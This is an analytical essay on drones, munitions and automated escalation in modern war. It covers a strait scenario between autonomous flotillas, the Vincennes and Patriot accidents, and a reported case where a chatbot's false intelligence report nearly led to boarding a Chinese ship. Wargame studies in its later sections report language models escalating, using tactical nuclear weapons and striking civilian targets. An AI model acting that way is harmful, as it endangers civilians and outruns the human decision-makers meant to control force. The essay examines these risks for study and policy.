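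| Huliaipole | November 2025 to January 2026 | about 18.5 km | 297 |

An army's daily rate of advance is a poor guide to how soon it will capture a city. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 26, 2025* (2025) put the Russian advance within Pokrovsk at 120 metres a day over nearly four months. Russia still had not taken the whole town, which covers only 11.5 square miles.

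Armies have moved much faster, including in this war. CSIS's *Russia’s Battlefield Woes in Ukraine* puts the advance at 80 metres a day for the French and British on the Somme in 1916, 1,580 in Galicia in 1914 and 3,220 for the German attack towards Oboyan in the battle of Kursk in 1943. Ukraine's own counteroffensive near Kharkiv in 2022 averaged 7,400 metres a day, by the CSIS figures in Ukrainian News' *Russia’s advance in some parts of frontline*. At that pace the Russians would have covered the distance to Pokrovsk in a week instead of almost two years.

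By 2026 the front line was moving so little that area is a better measure than distance. Russia gained 46 square miles from January to the end of October, compared with 1,874 in 2025, according to ISW figures in *Ten Months of War to Gain 46 Square Miles* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Averaged over a front of roughly 1,200 km, those gains equal an advance of about 4 km in 2025 (11 metres a day) and about 100 metres in the first ten months of 2026 (33 centimetres a day).

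A front can barely move despite heavy fighting. In November 2026 Russian troops took or consolidated 196.51 square kilometres and Ukrainian troops retook or cleared 214.21, according to the ISW figures in Факти ICTV's *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026). ISW nevertheless calculated a net Russian gain of 19.89 square kilometres, apparently because it also counted ground that Russian soldiers had infiltrated but did not control. An AFP analysis in Arab News' *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November* also put the gain at just under 20 square kilometres.

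### Why quick strikes go with slow movement

Both sides in Ukraine use drones to watch the ground near the front line almost constantly. ISW's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) calls the strip within 15 to 25 km of the front the kill zone, because drones there endanger any person or vehicle. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* describes vehicle movement within 15 km as difficult to impossible. Infantry have to walk the last 10 to 15 km to their positions, which takes three to five hours at 3 km/h.

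Faster strikes slow the movement of the army under attack. A company of armoured vehicles that gathered 30 km behind the line and drove forward at 20 km/h would be on the road for 90 minutes. If a drone crew needs three to five minutes to plan and carry out a strike, as NV reported, one crew with enough drones could attack the column 18 to 30 times before it arrived. At 45 minutes per strike, the crew could attack only twice.

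An attacker normally breaks through by gathering more troops at one point than the defender has there, but massed troops are now easy to find. ISW reports that neither side has been able to mass infantry or heavy equipment within 30 km of the front in the way a breakthrough requires. As a result, according to *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article from the US Army War College, forces must disperse to survive, come together quickly to take an objective, and then disperse again.

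Since 2025, Russia has responded with infiltration. Groups of one to three soldiers creep forward through cover or tunnels to a meeting point behind the Ukrainian positions. When enough have arrived, usually about a squad, they attack a strongpoint. A squad may capture a trench, but it can't drive 20 km into the gap, so the defenders have time to build another position further back. Mines and prepared defences add to the delay.

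Resupply has slowed too. In 2025 Russian trucks could use the highways to within about 30 km of the front at little risk of attack. In spring 2026 Ukraine began hitting trucks more than 100 km behind the line, partly with the Hornet, a cheap American-made drone with a range of 150 km. If such attacks push a depot back from 30 km to 100 km, a truck averaging 50 km/h needs four hours for a round trip instead of 72 minutes, and delivers less than a third as much in a day. The resulting shortage of shells builds up over weeks, even though each strike takes minutes.

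### Have drones changed war?

Stephen Biddle, a Columbia University professor who studies how armies win battles, thinks people exaggerate how much new technology has changed warfare. Biddle (2023), in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine*, accepted that armies have to keep adapting but saw no case for rebuilding them from scratch. His longer *Foreign Affairs* article, which Vandenbroeck reposted, uses tank losses to test the claim. Russia began the invasion with about 3,400 tanks in service and lost 50 to 96% of that number in the first 350 days, based on 1,688 losses confirmed by photographs and 3,253 claimed by Ukraine. Biddle argues that weapons in Ukraine have still been about as deadly as in earlier wars, and in some cases less so.

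His explanation is that the way armies use weapons often matters more than the weapons. According to a summary by SIWPS, his research institute at Columbia, both sides quickly learned to limit the new equipment's effect, so the results have looked much like those of the world wars. CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) also concluded that the change was gradual, noting that people still piloted most drones, few drones were networked, and each side soon countered the other's inventions.

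The rates of advance offer Biddle some support. Ukraine's 2023 offensive in Zaporizhzhia averaged 90 metres a day, close to the pace on the Somme, and it stalled when small attack drones were far less common than they are now. Trenches, mines and artillery can evidently stop an army without drones in today's numbers.

Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, argues instead in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) that the trends in Ukraine together amount to a structural shift in warfare. One version of this argument holds that cheap, precise strikes froze the front, and the events of 2026 are the best evidence for it. The Institute for the Study of War says it was "categorically impossible" in 2025 to bring armoured vehicles as close to the Russian kill zone as Ukraine did in spring 2026. By then Ukraine had spent months killing Russian drone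 operators and destroying air defences. In March its armour got 19 km behind previously observed Russian positions in one sector.

A larger attack, Operation Vivaldi, followed near Lyman in September. Ukrainian drones first cut into Russian supplies, then hit Russian drone pilots when the main assault began, which allowed tanks to move forward. The corps commander, Brigadier General Andriy Biletskiy, said his troops had retaken 107 square miles by mid-October. The tanks' advance after the strikes on drone pilots suggests that mines and trenches were not the only things holding them back.

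One of Ukraine's best corps carried out Vivaldi with ample resources against troops who were short of supplies, so it wasn't a controlled test. Russia also tried more mechanised assaults in November, hoping to use the autumn weather, but gained little. Biddle could fairly say that Vivaldi confirms his main point, since the army that used its weapons more skilfully got moving again. Cheap strikes probably did freeze the front in 2025, which his 2023 article could not have taken into account, but he is right that skill still decides whether an army can overcome them.

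ISW attributes part of Ukraine's improvement to better planning. It links this to a new corps structure and to the Delta mapping software, which the defence ministry made compulsory for all units in August 2025. The operation still took months, as the strikes on Russian supplies intensified in spring and the Ukrainians spent the summer preparing.

### Missiles that take years to replace

The 39 days of bombing and air defence in the Iran war used up a large part of America's best munitions. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* estimates that the war used about half of the country's Patriot and THAAD interceptors, which shoot down incoming missiles, and about a third each of its Tomahawk and stealthy JASSM cruise missiles. The replacement dates below come from *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, by Park and Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel. The pre-war stocks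 and the numbers of JASSMs, PrSMs and Patriots used come from Small Wars Journal (2026) and a second list in the same journal.

| Munition | Stock before the war | Used | Back to the pre-war level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk cruise missile | not given | more than 1,000 | late 2030 |
| THAAD interceptor | not given | about half | end of 2029 |
| Patriot interceptor (PAC-3 MSE) | 2,330 | 1,060–1,430 | three years or more |
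| SM-3 and SM-6 ship-launched interceptors | not given | not given | early 2029 |
| JASSM cruise missile | 4,400 | more than 1,100 | several months to a year |
| PrSM ground-launched missile | 90 | 40–70 | a few months |

Sources disagree about how much of the JASSM stock is gone. The figures in the table imply a quarter, CSIS says about a third, and Feldstein says about half of the extended-range stealth missiles. He may be counting only the longer-range version. Delivery times also differ, because Small Wars Journal counts four years from a new order, while Park counts missiles that the Air Force ordered years ago and is about to receive.

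American forces fired an average of at least 26 Tomahawks a day. Industry has recently built fewer than 200 a year, so a year's production would last about a week at that rate. Factories make about 650 of the latest Patriot interceptors a year, and the United States gets half. It used 27 to 37 a day, so its yearly share would last nine to twelve days.

Most of the delay is in manufacturing. Park expects the Pentagon to need six months to sign a contract for the JASSMs in its 2027 budget. The first missile should arrive 36 months later and the last one 11 months after that, for a total of 53 months. Software might shorten the contracting, but removing all six months would cut the wait by only 11%. New factories would help more. The makers plan to raise Tomahawk production to more than 1,000 a year and THAAD production from 96 to 400, though this will also take years.

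These shortages didn't stop the campaign. Park thinks the United States has enough munitions for any plausible course of the Iran war, and that the danger lies in a second war, against China. Even at one missile per target, Tomahawks and JASSMs together could have hit at most about 16% of the 13,000 targets, so aircraft must have hit most of the rest with other weapons. Aircraft could not fly close enough to do that as cheaply against an enemy with stronger air defences. According to a book on Maven that Feldstein quotes, the system can now support 5,000 targets a day. At one JASSM per target, that rate would use up the entire pre-war stock in less than a day.

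Iran's rate of fire fell too. It launched about 500 ballistic missiles in the first week, or 71 a day, and about 800 in the remaining 32 days, or 25 a day. Analysts had put its stock at 2,500 to 4,000, so it probably hadn't run out. It may have been saving missiles or losing launchers to American and Israeli strikes.

### What robots would change

A robot truck doesn't need sleep, so it could drive 20 hours a day where a human driver manages ten, and cover twice the distance on an open road. Robots also make losses easier to accept. An army that would not send 30 soldiers across the kill zone might send 30 robots and be satisfied if five arrived.

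However, the robots would be just as easy to see. A ground robot moving at 8 km/h needs two and a half hours to cross a 20 km strip, long enough for one drone crew to attack 30 to 50 times. Removing the crew would save no time at sea, because crews already work in shifts and ships sail through the night. An uncrewed warship would still take 12 days to reach Taiwan from California at 20 knots.

Small drones reduce the load on transport. A small attack drone with its battery and warhead weighs perhaps 5 kg, compared with about 45 kg for a 155 mm shell. But a drone with a 10 km range has to start within 10 km of its target. To attack a town 50 km further on, an army has to bring forward the crews or launch boxes, along with batteries, generators, fuel and radio relays, over roads that enemy drones are watching.

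Ukraine's ground robots still depend on pickup trucks to carry them close to the front, and 60 to 70% of their missions are logistics, Kate Bondar of CSIS says in *Ukraine's drone war is also being waged on the ground* (2025). Autonomous driving is also harder than autonomous flying. Swarmer put its software on ground robots about two years ago, Kryzhanivska reports, but navigation still prevents real autonomy, and the company and its partners are looking for a solution that doesn't yet exist in the form they need.

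### Fights that take minutes

Faster planning can remove most of the delay when weapons are already in range, such as an attack drone near the front, a ballistic missile aimed at an air base, or the interceptor launched against it.

Speed can even save munitions. Feldstein notes that defenders normally fire two interceptors at each incoming missile. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. Firing both at once lets 4% of the missiles through and uses two interceptors per missile. Firing one, checking the result and firing the second only after a miss also lets 4% through, but uses an average of 1.2 interceptors per missile. Against 500 missiles, the number Iran fired in its first week, the second method would use 600 interceptors instead of 1,000. The 400 saved are more than America's yearly share of new Patriots.

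Defenders can fire again after a miss only if there is time. THAAD may leave enough time because it intercepts missiles at high altitude, while Patriot engages them much lower, in their last seconds. Software could make a second shot possible by identifying a miss a few seconds sooner, faster than any person could.

Where forces are stationed decides how much of a war happens at this pace. Iranian strikes destroyed an American radar aircraft on the ground in Saudi Arabia and a $300 million missile-defence radar in Jordan, both within reach of Iran's missiles. The US Navy stayed farther away, and according to Park no warship able to fire SM-3 or SM-6 interceptors operated inside the Persian Gulf before the ceasefire. A cruise missile flying at 880 km/h covers 1,000 km in 68 minutes and 100 km in under seven. A ship 100 km from the launcher needs a full day at 20 knots to move out to 1,000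 km and gain the longer warning.

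## Unintended escalation between automated forces

A crew with seven minutes' warning has time to check whether a radar echo is really a missile. If software fires on the first warning instead, an error can start a battle. If the other side's software fires back automatically, the battle can grow before anyone in charge knows about it. Paul Scharre calls this a flash war.

Scharre borrowed the term from finance. On 6 May 2010 an automated trade interacted with high-frequency trading programs, and the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes (Defense One, 2015). Prices began to recover after the Chicago futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Regulators have since added circuit breakers that halt trading in a share when its price moves too fast. In Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre worried that battlefields have no similar safeguard.

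### How two safe systems can start a fight

Altmann and Sauer make the case in more detail in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). Altmann is a physicist and Sauer is a political scientist. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and they end the article by calling for a ban on autonomous weapons.

Altmann and Sauer picture a severe crisis in which two countries have deployed swarms close together. A side that waits may lose its weapons before it can use them, so its software has to dodge or counter-attack within a split second of any sign of attack. That reaction is itself a sign of attack to the other side's software. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, an abrupt turn or a malfunction could start the exchange. Altmann and Sauer expect people to keep only general oversight, because a radio command can take a few seconds to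 arrive and thinking takes minutes.

Engineers are unlikely to find out in advance how opposing automated systems could escalate a conflict, because nobody can test the two systems together. A navy can test its software against a simulation of the enemy's, but the enemy won't share its code and may change it just before a conflict. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists unanticipated escalation and poor reliability in unfamiliar environments as separate risks of AI-powered weapons. In a crisis, the two would occur together, since each side's software would be interacting with the other's for the first time.

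Automated systems can escalate against each other even when neither is faulty. In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs raised an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon. Michael Eisen, a biologist who noticed the price, worked out the rules. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at 1.27059 times the first one's, perhaps because the seller didn't own the book and planned to buy the cheaper copy if someone ordered it. Each rule made business sense, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 every round, enough to take a $100 book past $23 million in 52 rounds. One of the sellers eventually stepped in, before anyone had bought the book.

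The same arithmetic applies to shooting. If one side answers each shot with *a* shots and the other with *b*, every full exchange multiplies the firing by *ab*. The fight grows until something runs out if *ab* is more than 1, and dies away if it is less than 1. The flash-war argument depends on *ab* being more than 1, and the people who write the software's rules largely determine whether it is.

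Altmann and Sauer accept that their escalation mechanism requires both sides to have autonomous weapons, so it would not apply in a war against an opponent without them. The comparison with markets is also imperfect, because a trading program completes its action as soon as it places an order, while a missile still has to reach its target.

### Two flotillas in a strait

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys uses five invented scenarios to explore how these weapons might change a crisis between the United States and an adversary. A strait is a useful setting for another scenario because ships there can't keep far apart.

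Suppose two rival navies, Blue and Red, each have ten uncrewed patrol ships in a strait, with the two groups 30 km apart. Each ship carries four anti-ship missiles, so each side has 40. The missiles fly at 900 km/h and take two minutes to cross. Each side also has short-range interceptors that travel 1 km a second and can reach 15 km. The software on both sides takes ten seconds to react. It shoots at anything that looks like an incoming missile and answers every launch with two anti-ship missiles. One officer ashore on each side can stop the ships but doesn't have to approve their shots.

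At 0:00 a Blue ship's radar picks up an echo from the waves 10 km away, and the software classifies it as a missile. A real missile would arrive in 40 seconds, so there is no time to ask the officer. A standing rule could stop the escalation here by requiring confirmation from a second kind of sensor, such as an infrared camera, which would detect a real missile's hot engine but would find nothing in this case. Asking a second Blue ship would help less, because it runs the same software and might misread the same echo. Scharre warned about such shared failures in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), and Gizmodo quotes his extreme case, in which many weapons of one type fail at once.

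At 0:10 Blue fires two interceptors at the echo. They can't reach Red's ships, which are at twice their range, but Red's sensors detect two launches in its direction. The escalation could stop here because Red is far enough away to lose very little by waiting until 0:25, when the interceptors will fall into the sea. At a distance of 5 km, an attacking missile would arrive in 20 seconds, so waiting until 0:25 would leave Red only 5 seconds to defend itself.

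At 0:20 Red's software follows its rule and launches four anti-ship missiles, two for each interceptor. Five seconds later, it could have detected that nobody was attacking.

Blue's sensors detect four real missiles at 0:30. A better sensor would now only confirm the attack. Blue has the range and ammunition to reply, and the only rule that could stop it is one that limits its replies. Blue follows its existing rule and launches eight missiles. Red replies with 16 at 0:40, Blue with 32 at 0:50, and Red with its last 20 at 1:00.

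The launches have stopped because both sides have run out of missiles, but 80 are still in the air, and the first will arrive at 2:20. The officers received the alarm at 0:20. If they need a minute to understand it, they can't intervene until 1:20, when there is nothing left to launch. They might still be able to order their own missiles to self-destruct, if jamming doesn't block the command. But an officer who does so gives up his side's attack while the enemy's missiles are still coming, without knowing whether the other officer will do the same.

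The rule for replying makes an enormous difference:

| Anti-ship missiles fired in answer to each launch | Missiles launched every ten seconds from 0:20 | Total when the officers step in at 1:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 4, 8, 16, 32, 20 | 80 |
| One | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 12 |
| One for every two launches | 1, then none | 1 |
| None without an officer's approval | 0 | 0 |

The last rule has little downside at 30 km. Interceptors would still fire automatically, and because a real attack takes two minutes to arrive, an officer could take a minute to decide and still launch before the missiles hit. At 5 km the officer would not have that minute, and the pressure to fire first that Altmann and Sauer describe would be real.

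After the missiles land, perhaps most of the 20 ships have sunk, and nobody has died. Red has a missile battery on shore 300 km away, and its missiles take 20 minutes to arrive. If a standing rule lets the battery fire whenever the flotilla is attacked, the next round begins without a decision by either government. If the battery needs an order from the capital, the automatic exchange stops there, and crewed warships coming from the same distance at 20 knots would take eight hours. A battle could therefore be over before a minister hears of it, but it becomes a war within the hour only if someone has set other weapons to fire automatically in response.

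The risk of escalation could be greater near nuclear forces. Altmann and Sauer point out that swarms might threaten submarines that carry nuclear missiles, or the antennas and sensors a country needs to command its nuclear forces. A government might then treat a small battle near its submarines as the start of an attack on its nuclear weapons. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) also examines how AI in conventional weapons could affect the risk of unintended escalation between nuclear-armed states.

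### Three mistakes with automated systems

No flash war has happened, so the evidence comes from accidents that resemble parts of it.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket engines. In another Cold War incident, according to Altmann and Sauer, someone had fed training tapes into a warning system by mistake.

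Petrov had some time to question the 1983 alarm. Altmann and Sauer argue that people could double-check such alarms because bombers took hours to arrive and ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes. Petrov was also lucky that the false alarm showed only five missiles, an implausibly small attack. If it had shown 200, he would have lost his best argument for treating it as an error. Even if he had reported the warning as real, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to fire.

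On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Its crew were fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when the plane took off from Bandar Abbas, and the captain fired about seven minutes later. The Aegis system showed the plane climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. The mistake did not set off a chain of attacks, because no Iranian system was set to respond automatically. Two weeks later Iran accepted the United Nations' ceasefire terms in its war with Iraq.

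The Patriot accidents of 2003 involved more automation. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the US Army began developing Patriot in the 1960s to shoot down aircraft and only later gave it the ability to intercept missiles. The software therefore had to tell the two apart. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen (CNAS, 2017). The software had classified the descending Tornado as a missile aimed at the battery's radar.

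The F-18 case shows how a person can be present without making the decision to fire. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre describes how a Patriot battery detected what seemed to be a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to be ready, expecting to give a separate order to fire. But the software was in automatic mode, so the battery fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

Within two days of the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to his aircraft. He fired a missile at it and hit one of his own side's Patriot radars. Of these cases, this one is the closest to the events in the strait, because an automated warning led one party to fire at the other. Nobody was hurt, largely by luck, and the Patriot battery did not fire back.

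Very reliable software would still misclassify some objects, and a strict confidence threshold would still let some of those errors through. At 99.99% accuracy, a figure Defense One uses as an example, 100 drones that each classified one object a second would make an error about every 100 seconds. In a crisis with two armed swarms in contact, a single error at the wrong moment might be enough to cause escalation.

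### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in the CNN story *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described an error that people passed on. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

The claim came from a chatbot that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, which summarises CNN's reporting. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, so readers would have had no obvious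 reason to suspect that a chatbot had produced it.

Four people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely and learned how the analyst had produced it. They called the operation off, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

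One anonymous source said the report "almost started a war", but boarding a merchant ship might have led only to a diplomatic dispute. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Three senior Democratic senators later asked for investigations of this incident and of the strike on the school at Minab. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, the material the senators released did not independently establish either failure.

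If CNN's account is right, officials had time to prevent harm, but whether anyone did seems to have depended on chance. Ships are slow, and a boarding party needs aircraft, people and a plan, so officials had time to ask where the claim had come from. But no public account describes a compulsory check that would have caught the error. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that officials told CNN the government had no single set of standards for verifying AI output. Some also said that AI was putting analysts under pressure to work faster, and several sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust it without enough scrutiny.

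In this case, automation bias spread from one analyst to an armed operation. It was not a flash war, because no machine fired and people made every decision over a much longer period than the minute in the strait. The same report could have done more damage if it had led to a missile strike, because the officials would have had to notice the error before the launch instead of on the way to the ship.

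### Wargames and language models

Since governments can't safely stage a crisis to see what happens, researchers have tried wargames and simulations.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes one such wargame. It was published by RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. The players represented the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea in a future crisis where autonomous systems were common. Some players switched their systems to autonomous mode to show resolve. The systems then responded with force to a situation the players had not foreseen, causing unintended escalation.

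The result closely matches the flash-war argument but only weakly confirms it. RAND played a single game, and people decided how the imaginary machines would behave, so the result shows what informed people expect of automation. It is more useful as a warning about motives, because the players chose autonomous mode for its political effect rather than because they needed the speed.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models by having them run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, with the same model controlling all eight in each simulation. Each simulation began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the models chose from actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and in rare cases a model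 used nuclear weapons. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the study is now useful mainly for its method.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had much stronger models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against one another in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and chose an action from a scale ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear attack was rare. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to give in or withdraw.

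Two of Payne's other results are relevant to the strait. Threats provoked a stronger response more often than they produced compliance, which corresponds to an *ab* greater than 1. GPT-5.2 was restrained and won none of its games without a fixed end, but it escalated and won three-quarters of those with a deadline. A commander who tests such a model in an exercise without a deadline might therefore learn little about how it would behave when time is short.

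Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, measured which targets models choose. He ran 90 simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in crises set in three regions. The models acted as countries over several turns, while another model described the results of their actions. Each possible strike had an estimate of civilian casualties.

All three models attacked civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so an army's choice of model could change the number nearly fourfold. Average estimated civilian casualties per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall warns that his tests do not predict how systems adapted for military use would behave, and that decisions in such crises rarely have one right answer.

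These simulations all test how strongly a model responds, not how quickly. The models take turns, so neither can act while the other is computing its move, and the delay that makes a flash war possible does not exist. The results also depend on how the game is designed. A game that offers nuclear weapons as an option and measures success by who wins may encourage a model to use them. A model might also escalate because it treats a fictional war as a story that needs a climax.

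The nuclear games also lack a human comparison, and people playing them might escalate too. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China and asked language models to simulate the same teams. The models agreed with the experts on much of the broad strategy, but they could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected their answers significantly. This study is better evidence than the nuclear games against letting language models choose a response, even though it used older models.

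### Why machines might hold fire

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that machines could make some crises safer. A machine has no fear or instinct to save itself, so it can be programmed to wait before returning fire, as Altmann and Sauer acknowledge even though they oppose the case for these weapons. The *Vincennes* supports this view, because the ship's instruments correctly showed the airliner climbing while frightened people got it wrong. An uncrewed Red ship in the strait could wait for the missile to hit before firing back, a risk few captains would accept with 300 sailors on board.

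Losing a machine also puts less pressure on a government to retaliate than losing people does. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes in response and then called them off, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But governments may also find it easier to use force when they risk machines instead of people. Allen and Husain raised this worry, as did Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial executions, whom Altmann and Sauer cite.

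Armed forces have their own reasons to keep automation narrow. A weapon that makes mistakes faster than people can stop it may destroy its own side's aircraft, as Patriot did, and Altmann and Sauer describe this risk as a reason for militaries to keep people in the chain of decisions. The automatic defences in use when they wrote fired at missiles and mortar shells from fixed positions, ships or trailers, under tightly limited conditions. The Phalanx gun fires only at close range, so its shots seldom threaten the enemy who launched the missile, and its reply to the other side in the earlier formula is close to zero.

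Robert Work drew a similar line in 2016, while he was still at the Pentagon. He said the United States would delegate authority to machines only for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber operations and electronic warfare, but conceded that a competitor more willing to trust machines might force Americans to reconsider. This is the strongest objection to relying on restraint, because each side would be judging software it could not see. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* proposes an agreement on how to handle incidents between autonomous systems, which might ease each side's suspicion of the other.

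The likelihood of a flash war therefore depends less on how well machines fight than on whether governments let them retaliate. Altmann and Sauer note that the line between defence and retaliation is already hard to draw, because some automatic defences can target the source of incoming fire. A battery that shoots down shells is only protecting itself, but if it also fires at the gun that launched them, it can hit the other side's soldiers, and the other side's software may be programmed to retaliate in turn.

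## What political leaders need in order to steer a war

A rule against automatic retaliation gives a government time, but the time helps only if the government can act within it. Leaders can steer a military action when this condition holds:

*time to report + time to decide + time to transmit the order + time to obey it < time until the action can't be undone*

Response time starts when an event occurs that leaders might want to act on. Someone has to tell them about it, they have to decide what to do, the order has to reach the forces, and the forces have to carry it out.

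*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving them takes a repeated loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The left side of the condition is the time a government needs to complete that loop once. The paper also notes that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. For example, a president who can't stop a particular missile may still be able to end the war.

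Every strike is irreversible for the people it hits, so the right side has to refer to something larger that leaders want to prevent. The times for the four steps in the table below are invented but plausible. The available times are based on the pace of Ukraine's 2022 counteroffensive near Kharkiv, the flight time of a 1,000 km ballistic missile, and the imaginary battle between the Blue and Red flotillas.

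| What leaders want to prevent | Report | Decide | Transmit | Obey | Total | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their offensive crosses a neighbour's border 40 km ahead, at 7.4 km a day | 6 h | 24 h | 12 h | 24 h | 66 h | 130 h |
| The same, at 30 km a day | 6 h | 24 h | 12 h | 24 h | 66 h | 32 h |
| Their air force bombs the enemy's power grid, which is on the list for day four | 6 h | 24 h | 2 h | 4 h | 36 h | 72 h |
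| Enemy missiles destroy their launchers before the launchers can fire | 2 min | 5 min | 1 min | 3 min | 11 min | 9 min |
| Two automated flotillas fire all their missiles at each other | 5 min | 30 min | 2 min | 3 min | 40 min | 40 s |

The cabinet has plenty of time at the Kharkiv pace, but not after an armoured breakthrough. Even an instant decision wouldn't help then, because the other three steps take 42 hours. Better software could shorten some of those steps, so AI can speed up political control as well as combat. But it is safer to tell the army before it sets off which line it may not cross.

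In the air campaign, leaders can save the power grid with a day and a half to spare, but at the average rate of the Iran campaign, their aircraft would hit about 510 other targets while they did so. Even a government that can steer a campaign may be unable to prevent a mistake like the one at Minab, which only better checks before the war could have stopped.

The government would have to decide 60 times faster to control the flotilla battle, and no reform of cabinet procedure will close that gap. It can still control only what happens next, such as whether the missile battery on shore joins in.

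### Pauses and the premium on haste

Alexander George, an American political scientist who studied crises between the superpowers, drew up a list of what governments must do to get through a crisis without a war:

1. Keep top-level political control of military options, including alerts, deployments and minor actions.
2. Create pauses in military action, so that both sides have time to exchange messages, think and reply.
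3. Coordinate military moves with diplomatic ones.
4. Limit military moves to those that show resolve and suit a limited aim.
5. Avoid moves that look like the start of a large war, since they might lead the opponent to strike first.
6. Choose options that show a wish to negotiate.
7. Leave the opponent a way out that it can accept.

Control from the top shortens the left side of the steering condition, because orders don't have to be argued over on the way down, and pauses lengthen the right side. George's other requirements concern whether the opponent can understand what is happening and respond to it.

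George's advice conflicts with the case for speed. Boyd wanted the enemy confused and distrustful, and PLA writers want its command network to collapse. George needed an opponent who could think clearly and communicate. Both Boyd and George can be right, because George was writing about crises that neither side wanted to turn into a war, and Boyd about winning a fight that had already started. But when a government has begun fighting for a limited aim and hopes to settle soon, an army that has trained only to keep the enemy off balance will be working against its own diplomats.

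Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, gave the classic warning about haste in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He called the advantage of moving first, or of being quick to hit back, "the greatest piece of mischief that can be introduced into military forces". He was concerned about weapons that are powerful if used early and useless if the enemy strikes them first.

Suppose a government expects to lose 20 if it strikes first, 100 if the enemy does, and nothing if there is peace. If the chance that the enemy is about to strike is *p*, the average loss from waiting is 100*p*, so striking first looks better once *p* passes 20%. Now suppose both sides hide and scatter their launchers, so that a first strike achieves less. The government now expects to lose 30 if it strikes first and 40 if it is struck, and the threshold rises to 75%. Neither side's intentions have changed,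 but the government can now tolerate a great deal of suspicion that would have pushed it into war before. Each side also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which makes a low threshold more dangerous.

Schelling's argument explains the fourth row of the table. Eleven minutes is too long only if the launchers must fire before the enemy's missiles land. If enough launchers would survive the strike, the nine-minute deadline disappears and the government can take a day to decide. Automation can lengthen or shorten the time available. Cheap drones scattered over a hundred sites are hard to destroy, so they can wait, but a swarm parked in the open within range of another swarm must launch before it is hit.

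### From twelve days to a few minutes

President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. That day he and most of his advisers leaned towards bombing the missiles. He took six days to decide, and on 22 October he announced a naval blockade instead. The blockade took effect on 24 October, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles.

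On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without approval from Moscow, killing its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed four days earlier that the United States would respond to such an attack by bombing the battery responsible. Kennedy decided to wait, and Khrushchev backed down the next morning. If software had been authorized to carry out that rule, it would have launched American aircraft or missiles within minutes.

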